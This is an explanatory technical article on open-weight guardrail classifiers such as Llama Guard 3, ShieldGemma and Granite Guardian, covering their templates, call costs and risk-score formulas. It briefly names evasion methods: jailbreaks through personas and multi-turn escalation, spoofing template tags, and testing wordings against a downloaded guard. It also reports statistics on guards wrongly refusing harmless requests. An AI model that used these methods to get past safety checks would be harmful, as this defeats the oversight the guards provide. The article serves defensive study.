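# Open-weight safety guardrail models: how Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian classify text, and what each check costs

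## What guardrail models are and where they sit

A guardrail model, or guard model, is a language model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on examples of one narrow task) to judge whether text breaks a safety policy. It runs beside another language model, the host model, which writes the answers that users see. The guard classifies what users send to the host and what the host sends back. The policy is a written definition of what counts as a violation, and most policies are taxonomies, or lists of categories such as violent crime, hate or sexual content. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) notes that the guard can differ from the host in architecture and in weights (the numbers a model learns in training, also called parameters).

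Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian are three families of guard models from 2024. All three are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run them under a stated licence. In these and most newer guards, a second neural network processes the whole text again, and whoever runs the product pays for that computation at every check.

### The path of one request

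Suppose a user of a chat product types "How do I kill a Linux process?", meaning how to stop a running program. The application first sends the question to the guard, along with the policy and an instruction to classify the user's message. If the verdict is "unsafe", the application shows the user a fixed refusal and never sends the question to the host. If the verdict is "safe", the application sends the question to the host, which writes a reply.

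The application then calls the guard again with both the question and the reply, and instructs it to judge only the reply. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* requires the question in this second call because a reply is often hard to judge without it. If the guard flags the reply, the application discards it and shows a refusal, which wastes the compute the host used to generate the reply. If a product displays words as the host produces them, users will sometimes see the start of a reply that the guard then rejects. To avoid this, the product must hold the words back until the guard has judged the reply.

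Developers can check only the input or only the output, and in Meta's English tests the choice mattered more for harmless requests than for harmful ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports how adding Llama Guard 3 to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 changed the rates of violations (harmful replies that got through) and false refusals (harmless requests turned away). An input check cut violations by 76% and an output check by 75%, but the input check raised false refusals by 95%, compared with 25% for the output check. This is probably because an input check blocks borderline questions that the host model would have answered harmlessly. Using both checks cut violations by 86% and raised false refusals by 102%. Meta's model card for the newer Llama Guard 4, reproduced in NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b*, reports that in some internal tests the input check also cut violations more than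 the output check did, so the two checks may not be equally effective against violations for every guard.

Those percentages are relative to the host without a guard, and a rate that doubles from a very low level is still low. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a set of cybersecurity tests from Meta, gives absolute figures for borderline requests about computer security. The system wrongly refused 2% of them when Llama Guard 3 checked only outputs and 10% when it checked both inputs and outputs.

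Checking some of a model's replies as well as its prompts can reduce the trade-off between blocking harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) placed Jev, a classifier that returns scores instead of text, in front of a small host model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The host alone answered 73.2% of 720 harmful prompts. An input check reduced this to 2.4%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. A tiered version, which also reviewed the host's reply for 79 of the 970 total prompts, let through 5.6% of the harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, whose prompts were written to look dangerous, so wrongful refusals should be rarer in ordinary use than these rates suggest.

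### Why the host's own refusals are not enough

Developers train most host models to refuse harmful requests, but the training doesn't always work. Meta's testers got harmful text out of versions of Llama 3 by wrapping a request in a hypothetical scenario, giving the model a persona, or starting with innocent questions and escalating over several turns. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* adds that a model can have difficulty recovering once it has begun a harmful reply. A guard processes the exchange with a single question attached, and has no half-written reply of its own to continue. Llama Guard 3 cut the violations that remained after the host's safety training by 65% on average across Meta's benchmarks.

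A separate guard also gives developers more control. Retraining a host to tighten one rule is slow and may disturb its other behaviour, whereas a developer can switch a guard's category on or off by editing the list of categories supplied with the text. Products also need different rules. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) notes that text which is harmless in a tool for security researchers may do damage on a service for people in mental distress. A company that rents a proprietary host may be unable to retrain it, but can still put a guard around it. With this kind of situation in mind, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues designed IBM's guards for use with any language model (*Granite Guardian*, 2024).

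A guardrail model is itself a language model, so adversarial wording may get past it, as Fedorov and colleagues acknowledge about their own model. It may also lack the current facts needed to judge categories such as defamation and election misinformation.

### What a model computes during a check

How a language model processes text determines both the verdict and the cost of a check. The example here is Llama Guard 3-1B, a small text-only member of the Llama Guard 3 family, checking the Linux question.

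The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The question is about eight tokens long. Each token becomes a vector, here a list of 2,048 numbers, and the vectors pass through 16 layers in sequence. Each layer updates every vector with information from earlier tokens, a step called attention, and then transforms it with weights fixed during training. Each layer's output vectors are the model's activations. Because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, the activations at "process" and the question mark can reflect that the thing to be killed is a computer program, but the activation at "kill" cannot.

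After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into logits, one raw score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. Meta trained Llama Guard so that the next token is the verdict, "safe" or "unsafe".

A host needs many passes to write a reply. In the first pass, called prefill, it processes the eight tokens of the question together and produces the first token of the reply. It then produces the remaining tokens one per pass, in a stage called decoding. A reply of 200 tokens thus takes one prefill pass and 199 decoding passes. To avoid reprocessing the question at every step, the host stores the key and value vectors that attention computes for each earlier token in a KV cache.

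A guard's work is nearly all prefill. For the output check, it processes the policy, the question and the 200-token reply, and its first output token gives the verdict. Listing the violated categories takes a few more tokens. The host has just processed the same question and reply, but the guard has different weights, so it can't reuse the host's KV cache and has to process the text from the beginning. The compute needed for this second pass rises with the number of parameters in the guard. Probes, which are small classifiers that run on the host's activations, avoid the second pass.

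### How to score a guard

Developers compare guards using a few standard metrics, and a table with invented counts shows what each one measures. Suppose a guard classifies 1,000 texts, 100 of which are harmful.

| | Guard flags the text | Guard passes the text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless (900) | 45 | 855 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), which is about 0.71. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the guard flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%.

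Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common harmful text is in the test. If only 1,000 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and the guard still has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, it flags 800 harmful messages and 4,950 harmless ones. Precision drops to 14% and F1 to 0.24.

All four measures also depend on a threshold. A guard can return a risk score, its probability that the text violates the policy, and the developer sets the score above which the system flags a text. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Two further measures cover every possible threshold. AUC, the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate, equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect guard gets 1. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision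 against recall. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to only the share of harmful texts in the test, 0.1 in the table above, which makes AUPRC more informative than AUC when harm is rare.

Scores from different tests can't be compared, even for the same model. In 2024 Meta reported an F1 of 0.939 and a false positive rate of 4% for Llama Guard 3 8B on English replies. The Llama Guard 4 card uses a different in-house test and gives each hazard category equal weight. Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 61% on that test, eight points above Llama Guard 3. That puts Llama Guard 3 at 53%, lower than its 2024 score only because the test and the averaging changed.

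### From the first Llama Guard to the models of 2026

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, December 2023) introduced the first model in this line. Products could already call moderation services such as Google's Perspective API, but the Meta team found them unsuited to chatbots. The services did not distinguish a user's request from an AI's reply, and each enforced one fixed policy. They also used small models, which customers could not retune. The team instead fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to classify text using six categories, including criminal planning and self-harm, with separate instructions for prompts and replies.

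Llama Guard 3 followed in July 2024 with 8 billion parameters. Its taxonomy has 13 hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and a fourteenth that Meta added for attempts to abuse a model's ability to run code. Meta released a 1B version for phones and other small devices that September. Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* lists only the 13 MLCommons hazards for it.

Google released ShieldGemma the same July, in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. *ShieldGemma* (2024) explains that the sizes suit different uses, since a small model keeps delay and cost down when filtering live traffic, while a large one may do better as an offline judge. Granite Guardian 3.0, at 2B and 8B, covers more than harmful content. It can also flag jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its rules) and three faults in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents for the host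 to answer from. The fetched text may be irrelevant, the reply may make claims the text doesn't support, or the reply may not address the question.

| Model | Released | Base model | Sizes | Risks covered | Languages | Output | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Dec 2023 | Llama 2 | 7B | 6 categories | English | safe/unsafe, then categories | Llama 2 Community |
| Llama Guard 3 | Jul 2024 (8B), Sep 2024 (1B) | Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 | 8B, 1B | 14 hazards (8B), 13 (1B) | 8 (8B) | safe/unsafe, then categories | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 Community |
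| ShieldGemma | Jul 2024 | Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | Sexual content, dangerous content, hate, harassment | English | Yes/No, with probability | Gemma terms |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 2024 (paper in Dec) | Granite 3.0 | 2B, 8B | Harm and 5 subtypes, jailbreaks, 3 RAG faults | English | Yes/No, with probability | Apache 2.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Apr 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, pruned | 12B | 14 hazards, text and images | English and 7 others | safe/unsafe, then categories | Llama 4 Community |
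| ShieldGemma 2 | 2025 | Gemma 3 | 4B | 3 harm types, images only | English | Yes/No probabilities | Gemma terms |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | Apr 2026 | Granite 4.1 | 8B | Harm, jailbreaks, hallucination, agent errors, custom criteria | Not stated | yes/no, optional reasoning | Apache 2.0 |
| Shieldstral | Aug 2026 | 3B instruct model | 3B | Any policy the user writes, text and images | Not stated | Score from yes/no logits | Apache 2.0 |

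Meta describes Llama Guard 4 as its latest safeguard model. It is based on Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. Each expert layer in Scout has one shared subnetwork and sixteen optional ones, and a router picks among the sixteen for each token. Meta removed the routers and optional subnetworks, then fine-tuned the remaining 12-billion-parameter model. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, ShieldGemma 2 checks only images, so it complements the 2024 text models rather than replacing them.

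IBM has updated its family more often. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* presents Granite Guardian 4.1 as a direct replacement for version 3.3, but the new version is not clearly better at detecting harmful text. Its F1 score on safety tests unlike the training data fell from 0.81 to 0.79, according to figures listed by Ollama, a tool for running models locally. It improved most at checking whether a reply meets several stated requirements at once, where balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each of the two classes) rose from 0.458 to 0.844.

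Shieldstral takes its policy as a plain-language question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and returns a score from one forward pass. Mistral contrasts this with guards whose categories are fixed in their weights, though the difference is one of degree because the first Llama Guard already accepted new categories in its input. Mistral trained Shieldstral on sets of deliberately similar policies so that it would follow the exact wording of each. Mistral also reports that the 3B model matches or beats open guards up to seven times its size.

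Other developers have also released guardrail models. Alibaba's model team, Qwen (2025), introduced Qwen3Guard, which reports a risk level as well as a category. The most recent model covered here is PolicyLM-1.7B, which the company Musubi released in October 2026. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, describe it as taking a written policy and scoring several categories in one pass, fast enough for live chat.

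### What open weights permit

A developer who holds the weights can run the guard on local machines without sending users' messages to an outside moderation service. Fedorov and colleagues ran a 440-megabyte version of Llama Guard 3-1B on an ordinary Android phone. Developers can also retune a model, as NVIDIA did when it made the guard *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with its own 23 categories and support for nine languages. Researchers can inspect logits and activations, which outside services seldom expose. Attackers can inspect these too, and can test wordings on a downloaded copy until one passes.

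The licences set different conditions. Apache 2.0 allows commercial use, changes and redistribution, provided that copies keep the licence and its notices. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024), which covers Llama Guard 3 8B, also allows free use and modification, but anyone who distributes the model must display "Built with Llama" and start the name of any derived model with "Llama", as NVIDIA did. Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out needs separate permission, which Meta may refuse. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page requires developers to give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation before they can download that newer model. Google's *ShieldGemma* card also binds users to a list of prohibited uses.

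## How the text and the safety policy are put into one prompt

A developer has to give a guard both the text to classify and the policy to apply, but a language model takes only one sequence of tokens as input. Meta, Google and IBM therefore each publish a template, a fixed wording with gaps for the text and the policy. The application fills the gaps and sends the result to the guard as one prompt. Developers can't reword the templates freely, because Google and IBM fine-tuned their guards on prompts in exactly this form. Padhi and colleagues warn that departing from the prescribed use of Granite Guardian may lead to unexpected or even harmful output.

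### The templates part by part

| Part | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | Granite Guardian 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | None, only a task: check the user's or the agent's messages | "Policy expert" | "Safety agent" |
| Policy | All 13 or 14 categories, before the text | One principle, after the user's prompt | One risk definition, after the text |
| Text to judge | The conversation | The user's prompt, plus the reply in an output check | One or two messages, depending on the risk |
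| Question | Is the last message safe, and if not, which categories does it violate? | Does the text violate the principle, Yes or No? | Is the message harmful under the definition, Yes or No? |

Llama Guard 3's template uses "agent" to mean the host. It ends with an instruction to give a verdict on "ONLY THE LAST" message from the user or the agent and, if the verdict is "unsafe", to add a second line of category codes. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that the tags around the category list and the conversation are ordinary text, not reserved tokens. A user can therefore type the same tags, and an attacker might do so to make part of a message look like part of the template.

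Developers can insert Llama Guard's categories as bare names, such as "S10: Hate", or with a description of each. The template's descriptions differ in places from the definitions in Meta's model card for the 8B model. On the card, the sexual content category covers only erotica, while the template's description also covers depictions of nude adults. The card lists threats and intimidation under non-violent crimes, but the template's description doesn't mention them. The policy the model applies may depend slightly on which wording a developer uses.

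ShieldGemma's template contains a single principle, such as "No Dangerous Content". Google's wording for user prompts prohibits both harmful content and attempts to obtain it, while its wording for replies prohibits only harmful content the chatbot generates. Llama Guard's descriptions state what "AI models should not create" even when the message to judge comes from a user, so the model has to learn in training that asking for such content also counts. ShieldGemma's template ends by requesting a step-by-step explanation after the Yes or No, but applications normally read only the scores for the first token and don't generate the explanation.

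Granite Guardian's template has almost the same parts as ShieldGemma's. Its definitions range from narrow ones, such as profanity, to an umbrella definition of harm that begins "Content considered universally harmful" and adds only that the category covers many kinds of risk. The umbrella definition gives so little guidance that the model learns what counts as harmful under it almost entirely from the training examples.

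Llama Guard's prompt puts the policy before the user's words, so the model's activations for those words can already reflect the policy. ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian put the user's words before the policy, so the model can combine the two only at later tokens. The order also determines which computations a system can store and reuse, which a later section covers. Llama Guard prompts for the same kind of check all start with the same policy, while Granite Guardian prompts about one message all start with that message.

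### One harmless question in all three templates

The question "How do I kill a Linux process?" is harmless, but it contains a violent verb and concerns computers, so it comes close to several categories. It is eight tokens long. The token counts below are estimates from the published wording, and each family splits text into tokens slightly differently.

When Llama Guard 3's template lists only category names, the fixed wording takes about 200 tokens and the question makes up 4% of the input. With full descriptions, the fixed wording takes roughly 800 tokens and the question makes up 1%. The categories closest to the question are violent crimes and, in the 8B model, code-interpreter abuse. The name "Violent Crimes" alone does little to help the model interpret the word "kill", but the full description specifies violence toward people and animals, which excludes killing a computer program.

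ShieldGemma's fixed wording takes about 125 tokens with the principle on dangerous content, which prohibits harm to oneself or others and gives firearms, terrorism and suicide as examples. Granite Guardian's fixed wording takes about 110 tokens with the umbrella definition. A developer could instead use Granite's violence definition, which refers to physical harm to "individuals or groups" and so gives the model a reason in the wording to judge the question safe. The correct verdict is "safe" from Llama Guard and "No" from the other two.

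### How many calls four harms need

Suppose a developer wants to screen for the four harms that Google publishes principles for: sexual content, dangerous content, hate, and harassment. The table compares the number of calls needed to check one message and the total tokens the guard processes across those calls. Each call is a full forward pass, and a later section calculates its cost.

| Guard and policy | Calls | Tokens for the Linux question | Tokens for a 1,000-token prompt |
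|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, category names | 1 | 210 | 1,200 |
| Llama Guard 3, full descriptions | 1 | 810 | 1,800 |
| ShieldGemma, four principles | 4 | 610 | 4,600 |
| Granite Guardian, umbrella harm | 1 | 120 | 1,100 |
| Granite Guardian, four definitions | 4 | 500 | 4,500 |

For a short question, the length of the policy matters as much as the number of calls. Four ShieldGemma calls use fewer tokens than one Llama Guard call with full descriptions. For longer texts, the number of calls matters most, because every call includes the whole text again. A product that checks both prompts and replies needs twice as many calls.

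The rows don't cover identical policies. Llama Guard has no general harassment category and splits dangerous content among violent crimes, weapons, self-harm and others. Granite Guardian has no harassment definition either, although its violence definition includes threats and intimidation. The umbrella definition needs only one call, but the verdict doesn't identify the type of harm. A developer needs to know the type in order to, for example, show a helpline to users in distress but refuse requests for weapons. Llama Guard gives the type in the second line of its output, while the other two families need separate calls to identify it.

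Google bases ShieldGemma's overall verdict on the highest score across all the harms, so one mistaken check is enough to flag a harmless text. Google trained the model on six harms, adding violence and obscenity to the four above, but *ShieldGemma* reports results by harm only for the four. If each of four checks wrongly flagged 2% of harmless texts, and their errors were independent, together they would flag 7.8%. The errors probably overlap, since a text with violent wording may trigger several checks at once, so the true figure would be between 2% and 7.8%.

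A guard can miss many harmful texts if it is run with fewer calls than the policy needs. Padhi and colleagues compared the three families on a mixture of public safety tests but gave ShieldGemma only the principle on dangerous content. ShieldGemma 9B flagged 26% of the harmful texts, and 89% of the texts it flagged were harmful. Granite Guardian 8B, which had the umbrella definition, flagged 74% of the harmful texts. ShieldGemma's scores or the threshold of 0.5 may partly explain its low recall, but a principle about weapons and suicide also doesn't cover sexual content or insults. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how ShieldGemma performs with all its principles.

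The ShieldGemma paper describes a distinct policy for each harm, and Google's published results come from that arrangement. Google's model card describes the input as containing "a set of policies", which could be read as allowing all four principles in one prompt, but a combined prompt would need its own tests.

The sample in NVIDIA's *Prompt Templates* follows Llama Guard's layout but has the model rate the user's message and the reply separately in one call. This halves the number of calls, but the application can't check the prompt until the reply is written. The host therefore spends compute answering requests that an input check would have blocked.

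### Replies, documents and conversations

In an output check, all three templates include the user's prompt as context but instruct the guard to judge only the reply. A guard that judged both together might flag a harmless reply, such as a refusal to explain how to make a weapon, because the prompt was harmful.

Google's documents differ on how to order the prompt for this check. The paper and the card on the model-hosting site Hugging Face put the principle between the user's prompt and the reply, while the card on Google's developer site puts the reply before the principle. The paper's version is the safer choice because it shows the wording that Google used for fine-tuning. In that order, four calls that check the same reply against different principles have only the role and the user's prompt in common before their text starts to differ.

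Granite Guardian's three checks for retrieval-augmented generation each use a different pair of texts:

| Check | Texts in the prompt | What the guard flags |
|---|---|---|
| Context relevance | User's question and retrieved text | Retrieved text that doesn't help answer the question |
| Groundedness | Retrieved text and reply | Claims that the retrieved text doesn't support |
| Answer relevance | User's question and reply | A reply that doesn't address the question |

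To illustrate the groundedness check, Padhi and colleagues use a passage about *Eat*, a 1964 film by Andy Warhol that Jonas Mekas first showed in July 1964. The reply dates the showing to 24 December 1922, which the passage gives as Mekas's date of birth. The guard should flag the reply because the passage contradicts it. The prompt doesn't include the user's question, so a reply that repeats the passage accurately can pass this check without answering the question. Checking context relevance, groundedness and answer relevance takes three calls, and any checks for harmful content require more.

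IBM's 2025 documentation for version 3.3 extends the approach to agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. The prompt also includes descriptions of the available tools. In IBM's example, an agent tries to fetch comments on a video but passes the video's ID under a parameter name the tool doesn't accept, and the guard flags the error. Long tool descriptions lengthen the input, just as a long policy does.

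The families also differ in how much of a conversation they include in the prompt. Llama Guard's template can hold every turn, but the verdict covers only the last message from the chosen speaker. ShieldGemma's supplied code accepts a whole chat but extracts only the most recent message or messages. Granite Guardian 3.0's published template has one place for a user message and one for a reply, while IBM's documentation for version 3.3 describes an additional check on the last turn of a conversation.

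Including earlier turns can expose an attack that builds up gradually, which was one of the methods Meta's testers used against Llama 3. It also makes the input much longer. Suppose a conversation has ten prompts and ten replies of 100 tokens each, and the product checks every message. If each check includes the full history, the guard processes 21,000 tokens of conversation in total. With only the latest prompt and reply, it processes 3,000 for each policy it checks. A developer could compromise by including just the last few turns, although an attacker could then spread a request over more turns than the guard is given.

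Meta has kept almost the same template for Llama Guard 4. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for that model describes a prompt that includes all 14 categories by default and places any image inside the user's turn, split into 336-by-336-pixel tiles. Google's ShieldGemma 2, which classifies images, still returns a separate label for each policy.

### Policies written at run time

Developers can put their own rules in the policy section of any of these templates. The page with Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) includes code that replaces Llama Guard's categories with custom ones or leaves out selected defaults. For example, the developer of a general assistant might leave out the category for specialised advice so that the assistant can answer medical questions. Developers can also add sample texts to the prompt to show what does and doesn't belong in a new category.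 A model may not follow an unfamiliar policy as well as a familiar one.

ShieldGemma's results on 1,680 texts from OpenAI provide some evidence that the model can follow definitions other than Google's. The texts are labeled for eight categories, and Google replaced its own definitions in the template with OpenAI's. With each system at its best threshold, the 9B model had an F1 of 0.821, compared with 0.790 for OpenAI's moderation service. However, most of the eight categories, such as hate, harassment and sexual content, resemble the harms in ShieldGemma's training data, so the result is weaker evidence that the model can apply a policy on unfamiliar harms.

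Mistral designed Shieldstral around such custom policies. *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* describes an input made up of a fixed opening message and three fields. The fixed message instructs the model to answer only "yes" or "no". The Instruct field describes the setting and how strict to be, and can also list categories or define unsafe content. The Query field contains one yes-or-no question, and the Document field contains the text or image to judge. For the Linux example, the Instruct field could describe a strict safety moderator, the Query could be "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the Document would hold the user's question. The correct answer is "no". The fixed message and the first two fields take about 80 tokens.

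Shieldstral also lets a developer list many categories in the Instruct field and ask whether the content is unsafe, or run a separate call for each policy. In Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, a message that insults someone and warns of revenge scores 0.007 for hate speech, 0.998 for harassment and 0.798 for threats. One broad question would give a single score and hide these differences. The developer also chooses which conversation turns go in the Document field. In another of Mistral's examples, the field holds four turns between an assistant and a user in distress, and the Query is whether the assistant failed to provide crisis resources. Few fixed taxonomies could express that rule, because the fault is an omission.

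*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mistral's team tested its Shieldstral model on unfamiliar policies, using a new taxonomy of 52 detailed categories. A language model wrote pairs of texts, one violating the target category and the other a closely related one. For the physical violence category, for instance, one text described physical harm and the other a kidnapping, so the correct answers to the same question were "yes" and "no". A guard that flagged everything harmful would get the kidnapping text wrong. Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3%, behind the 94.1% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a larger open-weight guard from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

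The result is good evidence that Shieldstral can separate similar harms, but the policies were only partly new. Ten of the twelve broad groups in the test had a loose counterpart in the training data, though none of the detailed categories matched exactly. Mistral's team also wrote only one question per category, so the test doesn't measure how much the score changes when two developers phrase the same rule differently. The team varied the phrasing during training to reduce such changes.

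Google warns that ShieldGemma is "highly sensitive" to how a developer describes a safety principle, and may behave unpredictably when a judgement depends on ambiguity or nuance. Google publishes two wordings of the hate principle, so a developer who copies the sample prompt will enforce a different rule from one who uses the list of recommended principles. The sample prompt contains a short wording about promoting hate, while the list has a longer one that covers slurs and dehumanising language and explicitly allows positive references to protected groups.

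IBM supports custom definitions but says, in both the 2024 paper and its later documentation, that they "require testing". Its worked example is a rule against personal information, applied to a message containing what the user calls a social security number. The guard correctly answers "yes", though its written reasoning doesn't mention that the number has eleven digits, while a real one has nine. The answer is still reasonable, since a mistyped number may also be sensitive, but the example doesn't show whether the model would recognise such a number without the label. To find out, a developer would need to test unlabelled numbers, as well as harmless ones that look similar, such as order codes.

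## How a forward pass is turned into a verdict

After the application fills in the template, the guard model runs the resulting text through its layers and computes a logit for every possible next token. Simple code outside the model then converts two or a few of those logits into a risk score, which the application compares with its threshold.

### From the filled template to the last logits

The earlier question about killing a Linux process, together with Llama Guard 3-1B's template with category names only, comes to about 210 tokens. The last token is part of the template marker that opens the guard's turn, so it is the same in every check. The vector at that position therefore starts out identical whether the user asked about Linux or explosives, and information that distinguishes the two requests can reach it only through attention.

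In each layer, attention compares the last position's vector with a key vector from each of the 210 positions, then adds up those positions' value vectors, giving more weight to the ones whose keys match best. The keys and values in layer 16 come from layer 15's output at all 210 positions, which depends on layer 14 in the same way, and so on back to the first layer. The model therefore has to run every token of the template through 15 layers, and compute its key and value in layer 16, before it can produce the first verdict token. Only the remaining work in layer 16 can be limited to the last position.

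The model then multiplies the last position's vector by a matrix that holds 2,048 weights for each token in the vocabulary, which gives about 128,000 logits. A chatbot needs all of them because its next word could be almost anything. A guard needs only the logits for "safe" and "unsafe", or for "Yes" and "No", so the application discards nearly all the rest. (Some developers remove the unused vocabulary from the model, as a later section explains.)

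The sample code in Google's model card for ShieldGemma runs one forward pass, takes the logits for "Yes" and "No" at the last position, and applies softmax to those two alone. In the card's example, a user asks for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", the principle prohibits harassment, and the code prints a score of 0.731.

Softmax over two logits gives the same result as dividing the full probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", because the denominator that covers the whole vocabulary cancels out. The score depends only on how far the "Yes" logit exceeds the "No" logit:

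score = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives the 0.731 in Google's example, and a gap of 3 gives 0.953.

### ShieldGemma's formula

The *ShieldGemma* paper gives a more general version with two adjustable constants, T and a:

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + a) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2a)

LL is the log-likelihood of a token, the natural logarithm of its probability, so exp(LL(Yes)) is P(Yes). Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70, "No" 0.25, and all other tokens together the remaining 0.05.

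| Constants | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0, T = 1 | 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.25) | 0.737 |
| a = 0, T = 2 | √0.70 / (√0.70 + √0.25) = 0.837 / 1.337 | 0.626 |
| a = 0.1, T = 1 | (0.70 + 0.1) / (0.70 + 0.25 + 0.2) = 0.80 / 1.15 | 0.696 |

T is a temperature. Dividing a log-likelihood by 2 is the same as taking the square root of the probability, which brings the probabilities of the two answers closer together and moves the score toward 0.5. Any temperature above 1 has this effect, but it never moves a score across 0.5 or changes how texts checked against the same principle rank by score.

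The constant a also moves scores toward 0.5, most strongly when neither answer is likely. Suppose an application fills the template wrongly, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of only 0.07 and "No" only 0.025. With a = 0, the score is still 0.737, which doesn't reveal the error. With a = 0.1, it falls to 0.576. Google reported its results with a = 0 and T = 1, so neither constant affected the published figures.

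T is not the temperature that controls randomness when a chatbot generates text. If an application sampled the verdict from the model's probabilities, the guard in this example would answer "No" to the same prompt a quarter of the time. Guard software normally avoids this by taking the most probable token or using the score.

### Granite Guardian's sum over spellings

A vocabulary usually contains several tokens for the same answer, such as "Yes" and "yes". A model may split its probability among them, so a formula that counts only one spelling can miss some of that probability. Padhi and colleagues take the 20 most probable tokens, add up the probabilities of all the spellings of "Yes", do the same for "No", and divide the "Yes" total by the sum of the two totals.

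Suppose the probabilities are 0.40 for "Yes", 0.20 for "yes", 0.35 for "No" and 0.01 for "no". The "Yes" total is 0.60 and the "No" total is 0.36, so the risk score is 0.60 / 0.96, or 0.625. Counting only the capitalised spellings would give 0.40 / 0.75, or 0.533. A product with a threshold of 0.6 would block the text under the first calculation but not the second.

The Granite Guardian paper counts any token that contains "yes" or "no" after lower-casing, so "None" and "Another" would count toward "No". But the code in IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B* model card accepts only exact matches after lower-casing. The difference matters only if words like "None" get a noticeable share of the probability.

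The limit of 20 tokens has a larger effect when one or both answers are missing from the list. If no spelling of "No" is among the top 20, the code substitutes a negligible constant and the risk score is effectively 1. If neither answer is there, the score is exactly 0.5, which could be mistaken for an uncertain verdict when the real cause is a malformed prompt. The code therefore also returns a label based on the text the model generated, which is "Failed" if that text is neither "Yes" nor "No".

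The label and the score can give different verdicts. If the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to "No", 0.35 to "Yes" and 0.20 to "yes", its most probable token is "No", but the risk score is 0.55 / 0.95, or 0.579. Padhi and colleagues used the generated token to calculate precision, recall and F1, and the risk score to calculate AUC and AUPRC. A developer who copies their threshold of 0.5 will nearly always get the same verdict from both.

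### Llama Guard's verdict and category codes

Llama Guard's output starts with "safe" or "unsafe", and any category codes follow on a second line. Inan and colleagues chose verdict words that were each a single token in the first model's vocabulary, so one forward pass produces the verdict, and an application that doesn't need the codes can stop generating after that token.

Llama Guard 3's risk score is the probability of "unsafe" as the first token, whichever word the model generates. Meta's model card describes it as the probability of the first token, which a developer could misread as the probability of the generated word. If the model generates "safe" with a probability of 0.98, the risk score is about 0.02. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the probability of "unsafe" by the combined probability of the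 two verdict words, which is ShieldGemma's formula with a = 0 and T = 1. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for a local language context, also derives its scores from the first token's log-probability, because AUPRC can't be calculated from verdicts alone.

Some software doesn't expose the score. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documentation describes a wrapper that searches the generated text for the word "unsafe", extracts the category codes and leaves the score field empty, so a product built on that wrapper can't adjust its threshold.

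The first token's score covers all the categories in the prompt together, and the codes on the second line have no scores of their own. A developer therefore can't use one threshold on one call to be strict about weapons and lenient about specialised advice. Inan and colleagues obtained a separate score for each category by putting only that category in the prompt and generating one token. For Llama Guard 3's full taxonomy, this takes 14 calls. Each ShieldGemma call already covers a single harm, so a developer can set a different threshold for each harm without making extra calls.

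Scoring is simple when the verdict comes first in the output, but not every guard puts it there. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a platform with an adjustable threshold, notes that Qwen3Guard's output begins with the label "Safety:" before the verdict. The first token's logits therefore contain no judgement, and the paper concludes that Qwen3Guard can't support continuous adjustment. That conclusion is probably too strong, because a developer with access to the weights could add the label to the end of the prompt and use the logits for the next token. The resulting scores would need testing.

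### Choosing a threshold

The invented guard in the first section's table flagged 80 of 100 harmful texts and 45 of 900 harmless ones. Suppose it did so with a threshold of 0.5, and that its risk scores were distributed like this:

| Risk score | Harmful texts | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 55 | 9 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 25 | 36 |
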